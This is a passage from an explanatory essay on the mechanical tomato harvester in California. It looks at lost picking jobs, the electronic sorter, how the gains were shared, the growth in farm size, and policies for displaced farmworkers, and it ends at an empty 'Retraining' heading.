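The university did set up new programmes. Carlisle-Cummins says bad publicity forced it to open a Small Farm Center in 1979 to serve small and low-income farmers. In 1985 the California Agrarian Action Project helped write the state bill that funded the university's Sustainable Agriculture Research and Education Program. Carlisle-Cummins works for the California Institute for Rural Studies, which grew out of the same movement, so she may give the campaign too much credit. Still, both programmes began while critics were attacking the university for neglecting the people these programmes served. The Small Farm Center opened in the year the plaintiffs filed their suit, so the earlier campaign probably had more to do with it than the court proceedings did.

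These programmes helped farmers. The farmworkers' union had asked for research and programmes for people whose jobs were disappearing, but the university provided neither. The union had also forecast that machines would soon take more than 120,000 jobs in thirteen crops, which had not come true by the mid-1980s. Martin reports that California farms employed an average of about 220,000 workers in 1984, roughly as many as in 1960, because growers had planted more fruit and vegetables and the spread of machines had slowed.

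Martin blamed the slowdown on the ready supply of farmworkers, and the dates support him. The Center for Immigration Studies paper of 2000 says rapid mechanization lasted from 1960 to 1975, so it ended several years before the lawsuit and Bergland's announcement. Illegal immigration was already rising by then. The paper harshly criticizes Bergland, but it also says growers "were not forced to change" between 1980 and 1995 because they could find enough workers.

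When growers did need machines, some paid for the research themselves. Florida's citrus growers began funding inventors and manufacturers in 1995, when they faced cheaper foreign fruit and a shrinking supply of pickers. Manufacturers and growers also kept working on harvesters for hot peppers, sweet corn and snap beans, including some that public agencies had started developing. The long rise in patenting that San found for the braceros' crops continued after Bergland's decision and lasted into the 1980s.

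Politics probably did more harm to public research than to the sale of machines. Martin told CapRadio, a California public radio station, that young engineers and plant scientists "quickly realized" that labour-saving work would not help their careers and moved on to other subjects. The university had kept Hanna's project going through the 1950s, although braceros were plentiful, and it was nearly ready when they left. When workers were plentiful again in the 1980s, much of the research stopped. Cheap labour can explain why growers weren't buying machines in either decade, but not why the university carried on in the 1950s and not in the 1980s.

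If so, the controversy did growers little harm in the 1980s but more once pickers became scarce, because a new harvester can take more than ten years to develop and many of the people who knew how to develop one had gone. The bill Congress was debating in May 2008 included a billion dollars over ten years for research on mechanizing fruit, vegetables and other specialty crops, according to Fruit Growers News.

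## What did harvest workers lose, and who gained?

Harvesting California's canning tomatoes took 378,500 worker-weeks in 1964, the last year of the bracero programme, and 155,200 in 1970. These figures come from Runsten and LeVeen and cover seasonal labour from the start of July to mid-November. The last column below shows how much labour each crop would have needed at the 1964 rate.

| Year | Crop (million tons) | Worker-weeks | Weeks per ton | Worker-weeks at the 1964 rate |
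|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 3.00 | 378,500 | 0.126 | 378,500 |
| 1967 | 3.19 | 247,800 | 0.078 | 402,000 |
| 1970 | 3.36 | 155,200 | 0.046 | 424,000 |
| 1973 | 4.86 | 208,400 | 0.043 | 612,000 |
| 1975 | 7.27 | 252,600 | 0.035 | 916,000 |
| 1976 | 5.07 | 195,600 | 0.039 | 638,000 |

The gap between the two worker-week columns is about 270,000 in 1970 and 660,000 in 1975, but neither number measures the work that people lost. About 50,000 people worked in the 1964 harvest, for an average of seven or eight weeks each. At that rate, the 1975 crop would have needed some 120,000 people, and growers would have had to find them without the bracero programme. They would not have planted so much under those conditions, since the crop grew partly because the machine had made it cheap to harvest.

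Hand picking was also getting faster before the machine arrived. It took 0.152 weeks per ton in 1960 and 0.125 in 1962, so a hand harvest in the 1970s might have needed fewer people than the 1964 rate implies.

It is safer to compare each year with 1964. By 1970, tomato harvest workers had lost 59 percent of the weeks of work they had in 1964, but by 1975 the loss was only 33 percent, because the crop had more than doubled. Their total pay, calculated by multiplying the weeks by Runsten and LeVeen's wage index and adjusting for inflation, fell by almost half between 1964 and 1970 but was back to its 1964 level by 1975. By then the crop was worth three times as much, and the workers were mostly different people.

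### Braceros, local pickers and people never hired

The university's critics used a figure of 32,000 lost picking jobs. This is the difference between the 50,000 harvest workers that the sociologists William Friedland and Amy Barton counted for 1964 and the 18,000 they counted for 1972. Braceros held about 44,500 of the 1964 jobs and lost them when the bracero programme ended, before the harvester had spread. Because of the machine, growers did not need them back. Runsten and LeVeen add that without the machine some of the crop would have moved to Mexico, so rural Mexico also lost those possible jobs.

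That leaves about 5,500 local pickers, who had one very good season before the machines spread. Flavio Martinez, whose story Science for the People tells, earned between 70 cents and a dollar an hour as a bracero before settling legally in California in 1957. In 1965, hand pickers in one of the main tomato counties averaged $1.65 an hour. Within three years, machines were picking 92 percent of the crop, and the pickers had to find other work or take a lower-paid job on the harvester.

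The people growers never hired are the hardest group to count. To keep picking by hand, growers would have needed tens of thousands of new workers, paid at least the 1965 wage. The critics' figure assumes that the hand harvest would have continued at its 1964 size. Martin and Olmstead counted only the Americans who had worked alongside the braceros, and by that standard local people gained. If most of the 18,000 workers in 1972 lived in the United States, about three times as many residents had harvest jobs as in 1964.

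The answer depends on who would have replaced the braceros. The 1965 season partly supports the critics, because growers found people to pick four fifths of the crop by hand at higher pay. But that crop was 18 percent smaller than the previous year's, and the government let in some Mexican contract workers to help with it. A lasting hand harvest would probably have employed more local people than the machines did, but fewer than 50,000.

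### Sorting on the machine

About 80 percent of the workers in the mechanized harvest were women, whereas the hand-picking crews had all been men. A University of California study had recommended this change in 1965. Growers paid the first sorters $1.40 an hour, 15 percent less than hand pickers were averaging. According to Runsten and LeVeen, sorters earned 10 to 20 percent less than the average California farmworker and half as much as cannery workers who did the same job indoors. They attributed the gap between sorters and cannery workers to the lack of a union in the fields and the absence of white or male workers.

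Sorters stood instead of stooping, which must have been easier on the back, but they could hardly move from their places. They wore bandanas and sunglasses against the dust. Pickers could slow down and accept less pay for the day, but sorters had to keep up with the belt and could rest only when it stopped.

Some people did better because the machines created jobs for harvester operators, forklift drivers and mechanics. Growers paid these mostly male workers considerably more than they paid the sorters. The work also lasted longer, averaging about seven and a half weeks per worker in 1964 and eleven and a half in 1972. These averages come from dividing the season's worker-weeks by Friedland and Barton's counts of workers.

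Runsten and LeVeen say the change deskilled most of the workforce, because women doing simple, paced work had replaced skilled pickers. That describes the jobs fairly, but sorting gave a new income, even at a poor wage, to women who had earned nothing from the harvest before. Runsten and LeVeen also thought that women who worked only part of the year to supplement a family's income were less likely to organize, but many tomato workers went on strike within a few years.

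### The electronic sorter

Growers received $56.80 a ton for canning tomatoes in 1974, twice the 1972 price, and their workers wanted a share. Thousands signed cards asking the United Farm Workers to represent them. In August the union called a strike around Stockton. The strike spread south and west, and in September another 500 workers walked out farther north in Yolo County. Growers raised pay by 50 cents an hour to get people back into the fields, but signed no contracts. The next year, after California gave farmworkers the right to organize, majorities on about 20 tomato ranches voted for the union.

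Growers then began buying electronic sorters, which used infrared light and colour sensors to tell green tomatoes from ripe ones and cost at least $50,000. The machines sorted 19 percent of the crop in 1976, about 35 percent in 1977 and nearly all of it by 1981. Runsten and LeVeen say the sorters removed about half the labour that a harvester needed, and they cite an estimate that 12,000 to 14,000 jobs were eliminated. The state Assembly's research office had predicted a loss of 24,000. The union counted 27,000 harvest workers in 1976 and Martin counted about 8,000 in 1983, which would put the loss nearer 19,000, although the two may not have counted the same groups of workers.

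The electronic sorter displaced workers who, unlike the braceros, were still in California and expected to work. Martinez had worked eight seasons on one ranch, but when he came back in July 1976, the foreman told him there was no job because the new machines had cut each crew from 20 people to 5. Other families had spent their savings on the journey north. At the migrant camp in Madison, two thirds of families were sharing cabins, with 12 to 15 people in three rooms.

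Growers still needed people late in the season, because the device could not pick out overripe and rotten fruit. But many migrants now had only one or two weeks of work instead of eight.

Science for the People blames electronic sorters for the loss of 5,000 jobs in 1976 alone. Some of that loss must have had another cause, because the crop was 30 percent smaller than in 1975 and labour per ton rose slightly. If labour per ton had stayed at its 1975 level, the smaller crop would have cut the season's work by about 75,000 worker-weeks, but the actual drop was only 57,000. The sorters' effect would have been clearer in later years, when they sorted most of the crop.

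At least one grower bought electronic sorters to get rid of the union, not to save money. Bernell Harlan grew 800 acres of tomatoes in Yolo County, and many of his 155 workers had joined the 1974 strike. He fitted the sorters to his five harvesters and kept only 44 people. He said the device cost him more than hand sorting but let him "get rid of the trouble makers."

The savings were probably larger than he suggested. Fifteen sorters at the 1976 wage of $2.75 an hour, working ten hours a day for six weeks, cost a grower about $17,000. A $50,000 device that replaced them would have paid for itself in about three seasons, before interest and repairs. Harlan's account shows that the strikes influenced when growers bought the devices, but many would probably have bought them eventually without the strikes.

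The first mechanical harvesters made tomatoes cheaper to grow, and the larger crop that followed created some jobs. Runsten and LeVeen found no similar growth to offset the jobs lost to the electronic sorter.

### Jobs in the canneries

A bigger crop needs more people to haul it, can it and make the equipment. Brandt, French and Jesse estimated in 1978 that the harvester created about as many jobs this way as it removed. Charlton and colleagues mention the same growth in processing jobs and say the overall effect on the farm labour market is still unknown.

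Runsten and LeVeen accept the estimate but object that different people got the new jobs. Canneries, factories and trucking firms employed workers who were more skilled and better paid, many of them in unions, and farmworkers rarely got these jobs. The sorters' pay suggests that the objection is right. Canneries paid women twice as much for the same work, so the sorters would surely have moved there unless something was keeping them out.

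Some of California's new cannery jobs also replaced jobs in other states. As California's share of the American crop grew, canneries and farms in Ohio, Indiana and New Jersey lost work.

### How growers, canners and shoppers divided the gains

Growers made money from the harvester at first but soon lost most of the gain to lower prices. Runsten and LeVeen reproduce growers' costs per acre and the price per ton, both adjusted for inflation. Dividing the costs by the yield shows roughly what an average grower earned on a ton. The figures are in 1967 dollars:

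| Years | Price per ton | Cost per ton | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–64 | $29.10 | $26.00 | $3.00 |
| 1965–68 | $35.20 | $26.40 | $8.80 |
| 1969–72 | $23.00 | $22.70 | $0.30 |
| 1973–75 | $33.10 | $22.60 | $10.50 |

Prices stayed high while growers were changing over, so any grower with a working machine could do well. Once machines were picking nearly the whole crop, the price fell by more than the cost had, and the average grower barely broke even. Growers did very well again in 1974, when food prices jumped, and their workers went on strike that year. These averages don't include the many small growers who had given up tomatoes by then.

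The price fell because cheaper harvesting led growers to plant more. Canners benefited first, because they bought the tomatoes. *Statistics Brochure 2020* (2020), from the California tomato processor Morning Star, helps show how much of the saving they passed on. It divides the price of a pound of tomato paste, going back to 1966, into the cost of the tomatoes, the hauling and the processing margin. Between 1966–68 and 1979–81, the tomatoes in a pound of paste became 28 cents cheaper after inflation, and the paste itself became 29 cents cheaper. The processing margin rose only from 67 cents to 69.

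This suggests that canners passed on nearly all of the fall in the price of tomatoes and gained mainly by selling more. But the margin went from 113 cents in 1974 to 39 in 1979 and 104 in 1981, so a different choice of years would give a different answer. The series also begins when machines were already picking 70 percent of the crop, and higher yields account for some of the later fall in price.

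The companies that bought the paste could have kept the saving. The university's critics cited a 111 percent rise in the shop price of canned tomatoes, which looks suspicious because Science for the People gives a rise of only 90 percent for food in general. The essay also reports that Del Monte's profits more than tripled between 1970 and 1975 and that Heinz's doubled. Both firms sold many products besides tomatoes, so their profits are weak evidence that they kept the saving.

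The price comparison can't settle the matter either. By the essay's own estimate, the harvester saved $7.25 a ton, which would have cut the price of a can by only 3 percent if shoppers had received all of it. A saving that small wouldn't be noticeable against a 111 percent rise, especially if demand was growing, as Martin and Olmstead argued.

Economists have also tried to estimate the gains with models of the industry. Brandt and French simulated the years 1960 to 1977 with and without the harvester, under several assumptions about what growers would have had to pay hand pickers. Kim, Schaible and colleagues, in *Economic Impacts on Consumers, Growers, and Processors Resulting from Mechanical Tomato Harvesting*, reworked those results in 1987 and separated the canners' gains from the shoppers'. The table gives the gains in millions of dollars:

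| | Pickers' wages unchanged | 30% higher | Twice as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | 297 | 444 | 733 |
| Canners | 70 | 108 | 197 |
| Growers | 70 | 109 | 197 |
| Growers, in Brandt and French's version | −62 | −10 | 164 |

The middle column is probably the most realistic, since pay for harvesting tomatoes rose 26 percent in the first season without braceros. Under all three assumptions, shoppers got about two thirds of the total.

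The canners' share comes from their power as buyers. A canner who wants more tomatoes has to offer a higher price, and pays it on every ton. Brandt and French estimated that canners had to raise the price by about 0.61 percent to get 1 percent more tomatoes. The real price in 1977 was $32.06 a ton, so an extra ton cost canners $32.06 plus $19.70 in higher payments for all the other tons, or $51.76 in total. They would have stopped buying once an extra ton was worth $51.76 to them, but they paid growers $32.06.

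This calculation is correct for a single buyer, or for several that act as one. Kim and colleagues cite interviews in which growers said that most canners followed a price leader. But any real competition between canners would have narrowed the gap, so the calculation probably overstates the canners' share and understates the shoppers' share.

The estimates for growers are the least certain, because the two studies disagree on whether growers gained at all. Brandt and French fitted a straight line to the relationship between price and supply, which implied that growers would supply some tomatoes even at a price of zero. Kim and colleagues reasonably rejected that and assumed instead that the machine cut the cost of every ton by the same amount, which leaves growers better off. They admit that the result depends on this kind of assumption. The prices and costs of 1969 to 1972 look more like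 Brandt and French's version. In that version, growers would have been better off without the harvester if they could still have hired pickers at the old wage.

### Could the winners have repaid the losers?

Economists often judge a change by the compensation test. A change passes if the winners gain enough to repay the losers in full and still come out ahead, even if they never pay them. Schmitz and Seckler applied this test to the tomato harvester in 1970, when the last hand pickers were leaving the fields.

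They compared the saving in harvest costs, $5.41 to $7.47 a ton, with everything public and private researchers had spent developing the harvester. The gross return was around 1,000 percent, or about ten dollars for every dollar spent. They then subtracted the wages displaced workers had lost and found the net return still "highly favorable."

A return of 1,000 percent is less extraordinary after accounting for the years between the spending and the savings. Ruttan (1980), in *Agricultural Research and the Future of American Agriculture*, restates the result as an internal rate of return, the annual interest rate at which the project would have broken even. Without any compensation, the rate was 37 to 46 percent, close to the 35 to 40 percent an earlier study found for hybrid corn. If the displaced workers had received half of their lost earnings, the rate would have been 16 to 28 percent.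 Ruttan says investors usually consider 10 to 15 percent above inflation enough, so the harvester would still have been a good investment.

But the test requires more than half. Repaying half of a worker's lost wages fully compensates him only if he earns the other half elsewhere, and migrant pickers with few other skills may not have done so.

By a rough estimate, repaying workers for all the wages they lost in 1970, their worst year, would have taken most of what the machine saved that year, and possibly all of it. The harvest provided 223,000 fewer weeks of work than in 1964. At $1.65 an hour and fifty hours a week, those weeks were worth about $18 million. The machine saved between $18 million and $25 million on the 1970 crop.

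The test became easier to pass as the crop grew. From 1965 to 1976, pickers lost 1.8 million weeks of work, worth about $150 million at the same wage, while machine picking saved between $260 million and $360 million. The harvester passes over the whole period, although repaying those wages in full would have used up around half of the savings. This calculation leaves out the fruit that the early machines ruined, which reduced the savings in the first few years. It also counts every week that pickers lost, including the weeks that braceros would have lost even without the machine.

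Nobody compensated the pickers for any of their losses. According to Schmitz and Seckler, this was because the pickers were not organized and so never asked. Schmitz and Seckler called for policies to share the benefits and costs of new technology more fairly, and suggested that social scientists help design them.

It would also have been hard to decide whom to pay. A local picker who lost his place in 1966 had a fairly clear claim. It is less obvious what anyone owed a bracero who would have gone home anyway, or someone who might have taken a picking job in 1968 if growers had still offered one. Charlton and colleagues note that nobody even identified most of the people who lost out. The sorters who lost their jobs after 1975 would have been easier to find, because they came back to the same ranches every summer and asked for work.

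## Did the harvester make farms bigger and fewer?

The average California grower of canning tomatoes had 91 acres of them in 1956 and 362 in 1976, according to Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016). Critics of the harvester said it drove out small growers because only large ones could afford it. But California's farms were large long before anyone built a tomato harvester, so their size may also help explain why it was built.

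### The 4,000 growers

Writers on the harvester often say that it cut the number of growers from 4,000 to 600 and eliminated 32,000 jobs. The political theorist Langdon Winner made both claims in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). The main source he cites is *Tomato technology* (1976), by Friedland and Barton, the sociologists who counted the harvest workers of 1964 and 1972.

Later accounts have changed the numbers. An essay on the Switzer Network's website says that 4,428 of 5,000 growers went out of business within five years, and calls this 82 percent, although it is 89 percent. Slides on automation in the STS Roundtable's *Enhancing employee voice* (2025) say that 88 percent of tomato farms closed, which probably comes from the same two numbers.

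A 1964 survey that Runsten and LeVeen reproduce found only 1,072 growers. Of these, 697 had fewer than 100 acres of tomatoes and just 14 had 500 or more. Using the midpoint of each size group gives them a total of about 116,000 of the state's 143,000 acres. If there had really been 4,000 growers, the other 2,900 would have shared the remaining 27,000 acres, or about nine acres each. Some farmers did grow a few acres on the side, but the 4,000 may also include farms that grew tomatoes for the fresh market.

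Winner's figure of 600 growers for 1973 is more believable, because it implies 365 acres per grower, almost the same as the 1976 average. The table's numbers of growers for 1956 and 1976 are the state's acreage divided by the average acreage per grower. The 1975 count is from a 1980 study by Alain de Janvry, LeVeen and Runsten.

| Year | Acres of canning tomatoes | Growers | Acres per grower |
|---|---|---|---|
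| 1956 | 151,500 | about 1,660 | 91 |
| 1964 | 143,000 | 1,072 | 133 |
| 1973 | 218,900 | about 600 | 365 |
| 1975 | 299,200 | 845 | 354 |
| 1976 | 233,800 | about 650 | 362 |

The number of growers fell 36 percent in the eight years before 1964 and 40 percent in the next twelve. These counts come from different sources and may not match exactly, but they suggest that growers were leaving about as fast before the harvester as after it. Martin and Olmstead, using a different count of tomato farms, also found a faster decline before 1964.

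The average grower's tomato acreage, however, grew by about 5 percent a year before 1964 and almost 9 percent a year afterwards. By then, total tomato acreage was growing while the number of growers fell. So the harvester probably affected the remaining growers' acreage more than it affected how many growers left.

Growers who gave up tomatoes did not necessarily lose their farms, either. Many growers did not plant tomatoes every year, and the number of growers jumped to 845 in 1975, after two years of high prices, which suggests that some moved in and out of the crop.

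Winner's figure of 32,000 lost jobs also needs correcting, because he says that mechanization directly eliminated all of them, although braceros had held most. Brandt and French's *An Analysis of Economic Relationships and Projected Adjustments* simulates the industry without the harvester and estimates that by 1977 the machine was saving nearly 20 million hours of seasonal work a year, or about 40,000 ten-week jobs. By that measure 32,000 is too low, but many of the 40,000 are jobs that growers never offered.

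### What a harvester cost on 50, 100 and 300 acres

The early harvesters could cover about 100 acres in a season, and 65 percent of growers in the 1964 survey had less than that. A grower with 50 acres would have left his machine idle for half the harvest. To see how much this mattered, we can start with the price of a harvester, which Time's *Toward the Square Tomato* gives as $22,000. Spread over five years at 6 percent interest, that comes to $5,223 a year.

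Machine harvesting cost an average of $9.84 a ton in 1965, based on figures for 63 harvesters, compared with about $17 by hand. At 20 tons to the acre, a grower with 100 acres harvested 2,000 tons, so the machine itself cost $2.61 a ton. The other $7.23 went to sorters, drivers, fuel and repairs. The table is based on the assumption that this amount was the same on every farm.

The last column repeats the calculation for 1976, when a harvester and an electronic sorter together cost about $100,000. It leaves out labour and other running costs.

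| Acres of tomatoes | Harvester, 1965 (per ton) | Whole harvest, 1965 (per ton) | Harvester and electronic sorter, 1976 (per ton) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $5.22 | $12.45 | $23.74 |
| 100 | $2.61 | $9.84 | $11.87 |
| 300 | $2.61 | $9.84 | $7.91 |

In 1965 a grower with 300 acres needed three machines, so he paid as much per ton as a grower with 100 acres and one machine. A grower with 50 acres paid $2.61 a ton more, but still saved over $4 a ton compared with hand picking. On these figures, a harvester paid for itself on any farm with more than about 27 acres of tomatoes. If hand picking cost only $13 a ton, the minimum was about 45 acres.

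Higher wages therefore made the machine worthwhile on smaller farms. *Agricultural Research and Social Conflict* (Vandermeer, 1981) describes the same effect with the McCormick reaper. A Midwestern farmer needed more than 50 acres of grain to justify buying a reaper, and after thirty years only about a tenth of farmers had bought one. The Civil War then took away harvest workers and raised wages, and by 1865 machines were cutting over half of the region's grain.

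Small tomato growers had more trouble finding the money for a harvester. A 50-acre crop brought in about $25,000 at the 1964 price, and the machine cost nearly that much. The grower also needed bins and forklifts. If the harvester ruined much of his crop in its first season, he could have struggled to repay the loan.

A grower did not have to buy a harvester alone. Some canners leased harvesters to their growers, and two neighbours with 50 acres each could share one if they planted at different times. Bernell Harlan, a Yolo County grower, was only part owner of his two harvesters when Time interviewed him.

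By 1976 it was much harder to be a small grower. For a grower with 50 acres, the new equipment alone would have cost $23.70 per ton of tomatoes, half the sale price. Harlan was then using five harvesters on 800 acres. Machines kept getting faster, and by 2000 one could harvest 800 acres, according to the California Department of Food and Agriculture.

### Langdon Winner's argument

Winner wanted to show that machines and buildings can have political effects because of their design, not just their use. His best-known example is Robert Moses, who planned New York's parkways. In Winner's account, Moses built bridges on Long Island too low for buses, to keep poor and black New Yorkers away from his parks.

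Winner does not accuse the harvester's inventors of anything similar, and notes that Friedland and Barton cleared them of any wish to concentrate the industry. He thinks this could happen without anyone intending it, because university research had favoured large farm businesses for decades. Each new machine suited farms that were already large and made them more profitable, which encouraged more research of the same kind. He calls the harvester "an embodiment" of this pattern.

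The evidence partly supports this. A few of the larger growers worked with the university and the machinery companies to test the harvester between 1959 and 1964, so it is not surprising that it suited large growers. Engineers could also have designed a smaller machine. When western harvesters cost over $35,000, others were developing models for eastern farms at $15,000 to $20,000.

But small farms would still have been at a disadvantage with a smaller machine. In 1986, a Pennsylvania company began selling a tractor-pulled harvester for small farms. Huffman reports that growers in the Midwest and Pennsylvania who used it paid about $48 a ton to harvest their tomatoes, compared with $28 in California. Weather and yields may explain some of the difference.

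Winner goes too far when he says that the machines' size and cost made them "compatible only with a highly concentrated form of tomato growing." He gives their price as more than $50,000, roughly twice what growers had paid in the 1960s. Most of the decline he describes had happened by 1973, before the electronic sorter spread, and until then a grower with 50 acres could still have used a harvester profitably.

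Runsten and LeVeen are as critical of large growers as Winner is, but they doubt that machines created large farms in California. Census figures support them. In California, farms of 1,000 acres or more increased their share of cropland from 45.8 percent in 1959 to 55.4 percent in 1974. The share held by such farms rose faster nationally, from 19.9 to 33.7 percent, and very little of that land grew tomatoes.

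Scholars still return to Winner's question. *Do Artifacts Have Political Economy?* (2025), an article in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, takes up a version of it about economic arrangements. That version seems to fit the harvester better, because a small grower's prospects depended so much on credit, leases and his contract with a canner.

### Large growers and new land

Canners strongly influenced which growers survived, because they chose whether to lease machines to their existing growers or look for larger growers. Growers had little say in the planning. At a 1966 conference on mechanizing the harvest, a Heinz manager estimated that the processors in the room handled 90 percent of the country's processing tomatoes, while the growers who attended made up less than 1 percent of the industry. He said mechanization was "the only choice" if the industry was to keep expanding.

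Growers had planted most of their canning tomatoes in the small fields of the Sacramento Delta and around Davis and Woodland. De la Peña describes how production shifted south to the flatter land around Fresno. Runsten and LeVeen say almost all of the later growth took place in this southern part of the Central Valley, on large, newly irrigated farms.

These farms would have raised the average acreage even if every small grower in the north had stayed. They were large for reasons unrelated to tomatoes, but the harvester and the new varieties made it possible to grow tomatoes there. The harvester therefore helped some tomato growers expand and also moved the crop onto farms that were already big.

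The growers who remained had more power over price. Friedland and Barton's *Destalking the Wily Tomato* (1975) lists price bargaining among the effects of mechanization, along with fewer and more specialized growers. The California Tomato Growers Association began bargaining with canners in 1974, and by 1979 about 70 percent of the state's growers belonged to it. Several hundred large growers are presumably easier to organize than a thousand or more small ones.

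### Losses in the East and pressure in Ohio

California grew about half of the country's canning tomatoes in the early 1960s, hardly more than ten years before. Runsten and LeVeen put its share in 1980 at over 90 percent. The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* (2021) gives 85 percent, which fits better with Brandt and French's average for the late 1970s. The tonnages below are their regional shares multiplied by their national totals:

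| Region | Share, 1950–52 | Share, 1976–79 | Approximate tons a year, early 1950s | Approximate tons a year, late 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 48% | 83% | 1,600,000 | 5,800,000 |
| Midwest | 19% | 10% | 650,000 | 700,000 |
| East | 27% | 4% | 900,000 | 300,000 |

The Midwest's share halved, but the region produced about as many tomatoes as before. The East, which includes states such as Maryland and Delaware, lost around two thirds of its crop. California's cheaper harvest was probably one of the main causes, since California's share had barely changed before the harvester arrived. Economists also expected water-pollution rules to close many small canneries in both regions.

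Ohio growers stayed in business but had to sell at prices that competed with California's. Vandermeer, a biologist who was active in the Ohio farmworkers' union, describes how little control the growers had. In 1978, growers' contracts with one Libby's cannery covered 5 to 200 acres. The company owned the tomato plants, inspected every farm weekly and told growers what to spray.

About 10,000 migrant workers picked the Ohio crop. Their union, the Farm Labor Organizing Committee, won contracts with many growers in the early 1970s. But the canners paid so little for tomatoes that growers could hardly afford higher wages, and small growers often switched to other crops when workers asked for more. So the union decided it had to bargain with the canners as well. From 1978 to 1980 it struck farms that supplied Libby's and Campbell's and demanded a seat in the yearly contract talks between canners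 and growers.

Libby's sued the union for $1.8 million. Within a month it had assembled a huge new evaporator, which makes tomato concentrate and helps a cannery handle the rush of fruit from a mechanical harvest. A company could hardly order and install such equipment in a month, so Libby's had probably planned it before the strike. When one large canner then made its growers mechanize, the workers tried to form an alliance with the small farmers this threatened. According to Runsten and LeVeen, the attempt failed and the workers did not win higher wages.

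The union had expected its strikes to speed up mechanization, and it did not oppose the machines. It wanted workers who lost their jobs to the machines to get training for new ones, and support for their families until they found work.

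## Which policies helped displaced harvest workers?

The Ohio tomato pickers' union asked for training for workers who lost their jobs to machines, and for income until they found new ones. We can judge the period's policies by a similar standard. A policy worked if it reached displaced workers, replaced a measurable part of their income or led them to other work, and lasted through the next change in technology or labour supply.

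Ending the bracero programme did not measurably raise farm wages, and limiting university research gave displaced workers no money. Hardly any other policies were in place for the hand pickers who lost their jobs between 1965 and 1969. Congress first offered unemployment benefits to farm workers on a wide scale in December 1974, and California gave them the right to organize in 1975. Both measures were in place when electronic machines began replacing the workers who sorted the harvest, a year or so later.

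### Unemployment insurance

American employers pay a tax on wages that funds unemployment insurance for the workers they lay off. Congress left farm workers out when it set up the system in 1935. *Unemployment Insurance and Agricultural Employment*, a chapter in Pederson and Dahl's *Agricultural Employment Law and Policy* (1981), lists the reasons people gave over the years for excluding them: seasonal workers would draw out more than their employers paid in, small farmers could not keep the records, and some people would work just long enough to qualify.

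The recession of the mid-1970s persuaded Congress to create a temporary programme, Special Unemployment Assistance, for workers whom the regular system excluded. The federal government paid for it and treated farms like other businesses. In 1976 Congress passed permanent coverage to start in January 1978, but only for large farms. It had already rejected a middle course, which researchers from an 18-state project had recommended in 1973:

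| Rule | Smallest farm covered | Share of hired farm workers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' proposal, 1973 | 4 workers for 20 weeks, or $5,000 in wages in a quarter | 69% |
| Temporary programme, 1974–77 | 1 worker for 20 weeks, or $1,500 in a quarter | Nearly all |
| Permanent law, from 1978 | 10 workers for 20 weeks, or $20,000 in a quarter | About 40% |

The temporary programme provided evidence on the old objections. Just over a million people drew benefits from it in 1975, and about 70,000 of them, or 7 percent, were farm workers. Well over a million farm workers were covered, so only a small share of them claimed. States set benefits at about half of a worker's wage, but Mathematica Policy Research, which evaluated the programme, calculated that they replaced 76 percent of what recipients had earned after taxes and the costs of having a job. The evaluators found little sign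 that this discouraged farm workers from working. According to Pederson and Dahl, the evaluators did not report how much money farm workers received.

There is less evidence on the permanent law. Elterich and Graham (1977), in *Impact of P.L. 94-566 on Agricultural Employers and Unemployment Insurance Trust Funds*, forecast its effects using a 1971 survey of hired workers in fifteen states. California also covered farm workers under its own law, and Martin reports that two thirds of the farm workers in a 1983 survey there drew unemployment benefits. No other policy of the period paid so many harvest workers when they were out of work.

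But unemployment insurance is designed for people between jobs. Most states paid benefits for at most 26 weeks, after which a worker had to earn eligibility again. In Minnesota, for example, a worker needed at least 15 weeks of covered work in the previous year to qualify, and 30 weeks of work earned 21 weeks of benefits. Workers in California's tomato harvest averaged eleven and a half weeks in 1972, so they would have needed other jobs to qualify under a rule like Minnesota's. Many of the people in the 1983 survey probably drew benefits each winter and returned to the fields in spring. A sorter whose job was permanently gone could get through the first winter on benefits, but not the following years.

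### Minimum wages

Congress extended the federal minimum wage to large farms in 1967 and scheduled the farm rate to reach the general level by 1978. *Migrant Agricultural Employment Law* (1993) puts the coverage threshold at 500 man-days of labour. A grower with 20 people on one harvester would have reached that in 25 days, so the law probably applied to most of the tomato harvest.

A minimum wage does nothing for workers whom machines have replaced, and by raising the cost of hand labour it gives employers another reason to buy machines. For those who still had jobs, how much it helped depended on honest records of their hours. The Texas Observer (1978) described contractors who paid by the piece and, when a crew earned less than the minimum wage, wrote down fewer hours than the crew had worked so that the pay appeared to meet it. Neither source estimates how much pay workers lost in this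 way.

### The right to organize

When Congress protected the right to form unions in 1935, some supporters of the bill gave up on covering farm workers so that it would pass. One congressman said he believed in "biting off one mouthful at a time." Pederson and Dahl note that no farmworkers' union sent anyone to testify.

Forty years later, California's Agricultural Labor Relations Act gave farm workers the right to hold union elections and required growers to bargain with the unions that won. A grower who refused to bargain in good faith could be ordered to pay his workers the difference between their wages and what they would probably have earned under a contract.

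By 1985 the state had held over 900 farm union elections, and unions had won more than 70 percent of them. Martin found that over a third of these victories had not produced a contract. Only about 400 farms, 1 percent of the state's farm employers, had a union contract, and almost 60 percent of those contracts were with unions of dairy workers in Southern California. The United Farm Workers had about 115 contracts, which covered about 21,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of the state's average farm employment.

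Workers with contracts did well. Martin compared their raises with other workers' between 1979 and 1984:

| Workers | Rise in hourly pay, 1979–84 |
|---|---|
| Unionized vegetable workers | 100% |
| Unionized mushroom, grape and nursery workers | 50% |
| All private nonfarm workers | 35% |
| All US farm workers | 29% |
| All California field workers | 27% |

In 1978 the average nonfarm worker earned 70 percent more than a vegetable worker on the union minimum. By 1984 the difference was 19 percent. Unions may have organized the farms that could best afford higher wages, so they may not have caused the whole gain.

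These raises went to people who kept their jobs, and in the tomato harvest a new machine soon led to a pay cut. Growers had raised pay by 50 cents an hour to end the strikes of 1974. In 1976, according to Science for the People, workers who still found jobs after growers bought electronic sorters had to accept 25 cents an hour less.

### Bargaining over the machines

A union contract can require employers to negotiate before bringing in a machine, or to pay the workers it replaces. The United Farm Workers tried to address mechanization in its contracts after 1975. By the union's own account in The Nation, the results varied by employer, and growers who agreed to its terms found it hard to compete with those who had not. Supporting former pickers added to a grower's costs, but canners had no reason to pay more for his tomatoes.

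The union then appealed to growers' sense of responsibility. When that also failed, it turned to the legislature. The tax that legislators rejected in 1977 would have solved the problem of competition within California, because every grower would have paid it. The union did not report how many workers its contract terms had protected, so we can't tell whether the terms helped anyone.

### Retraining

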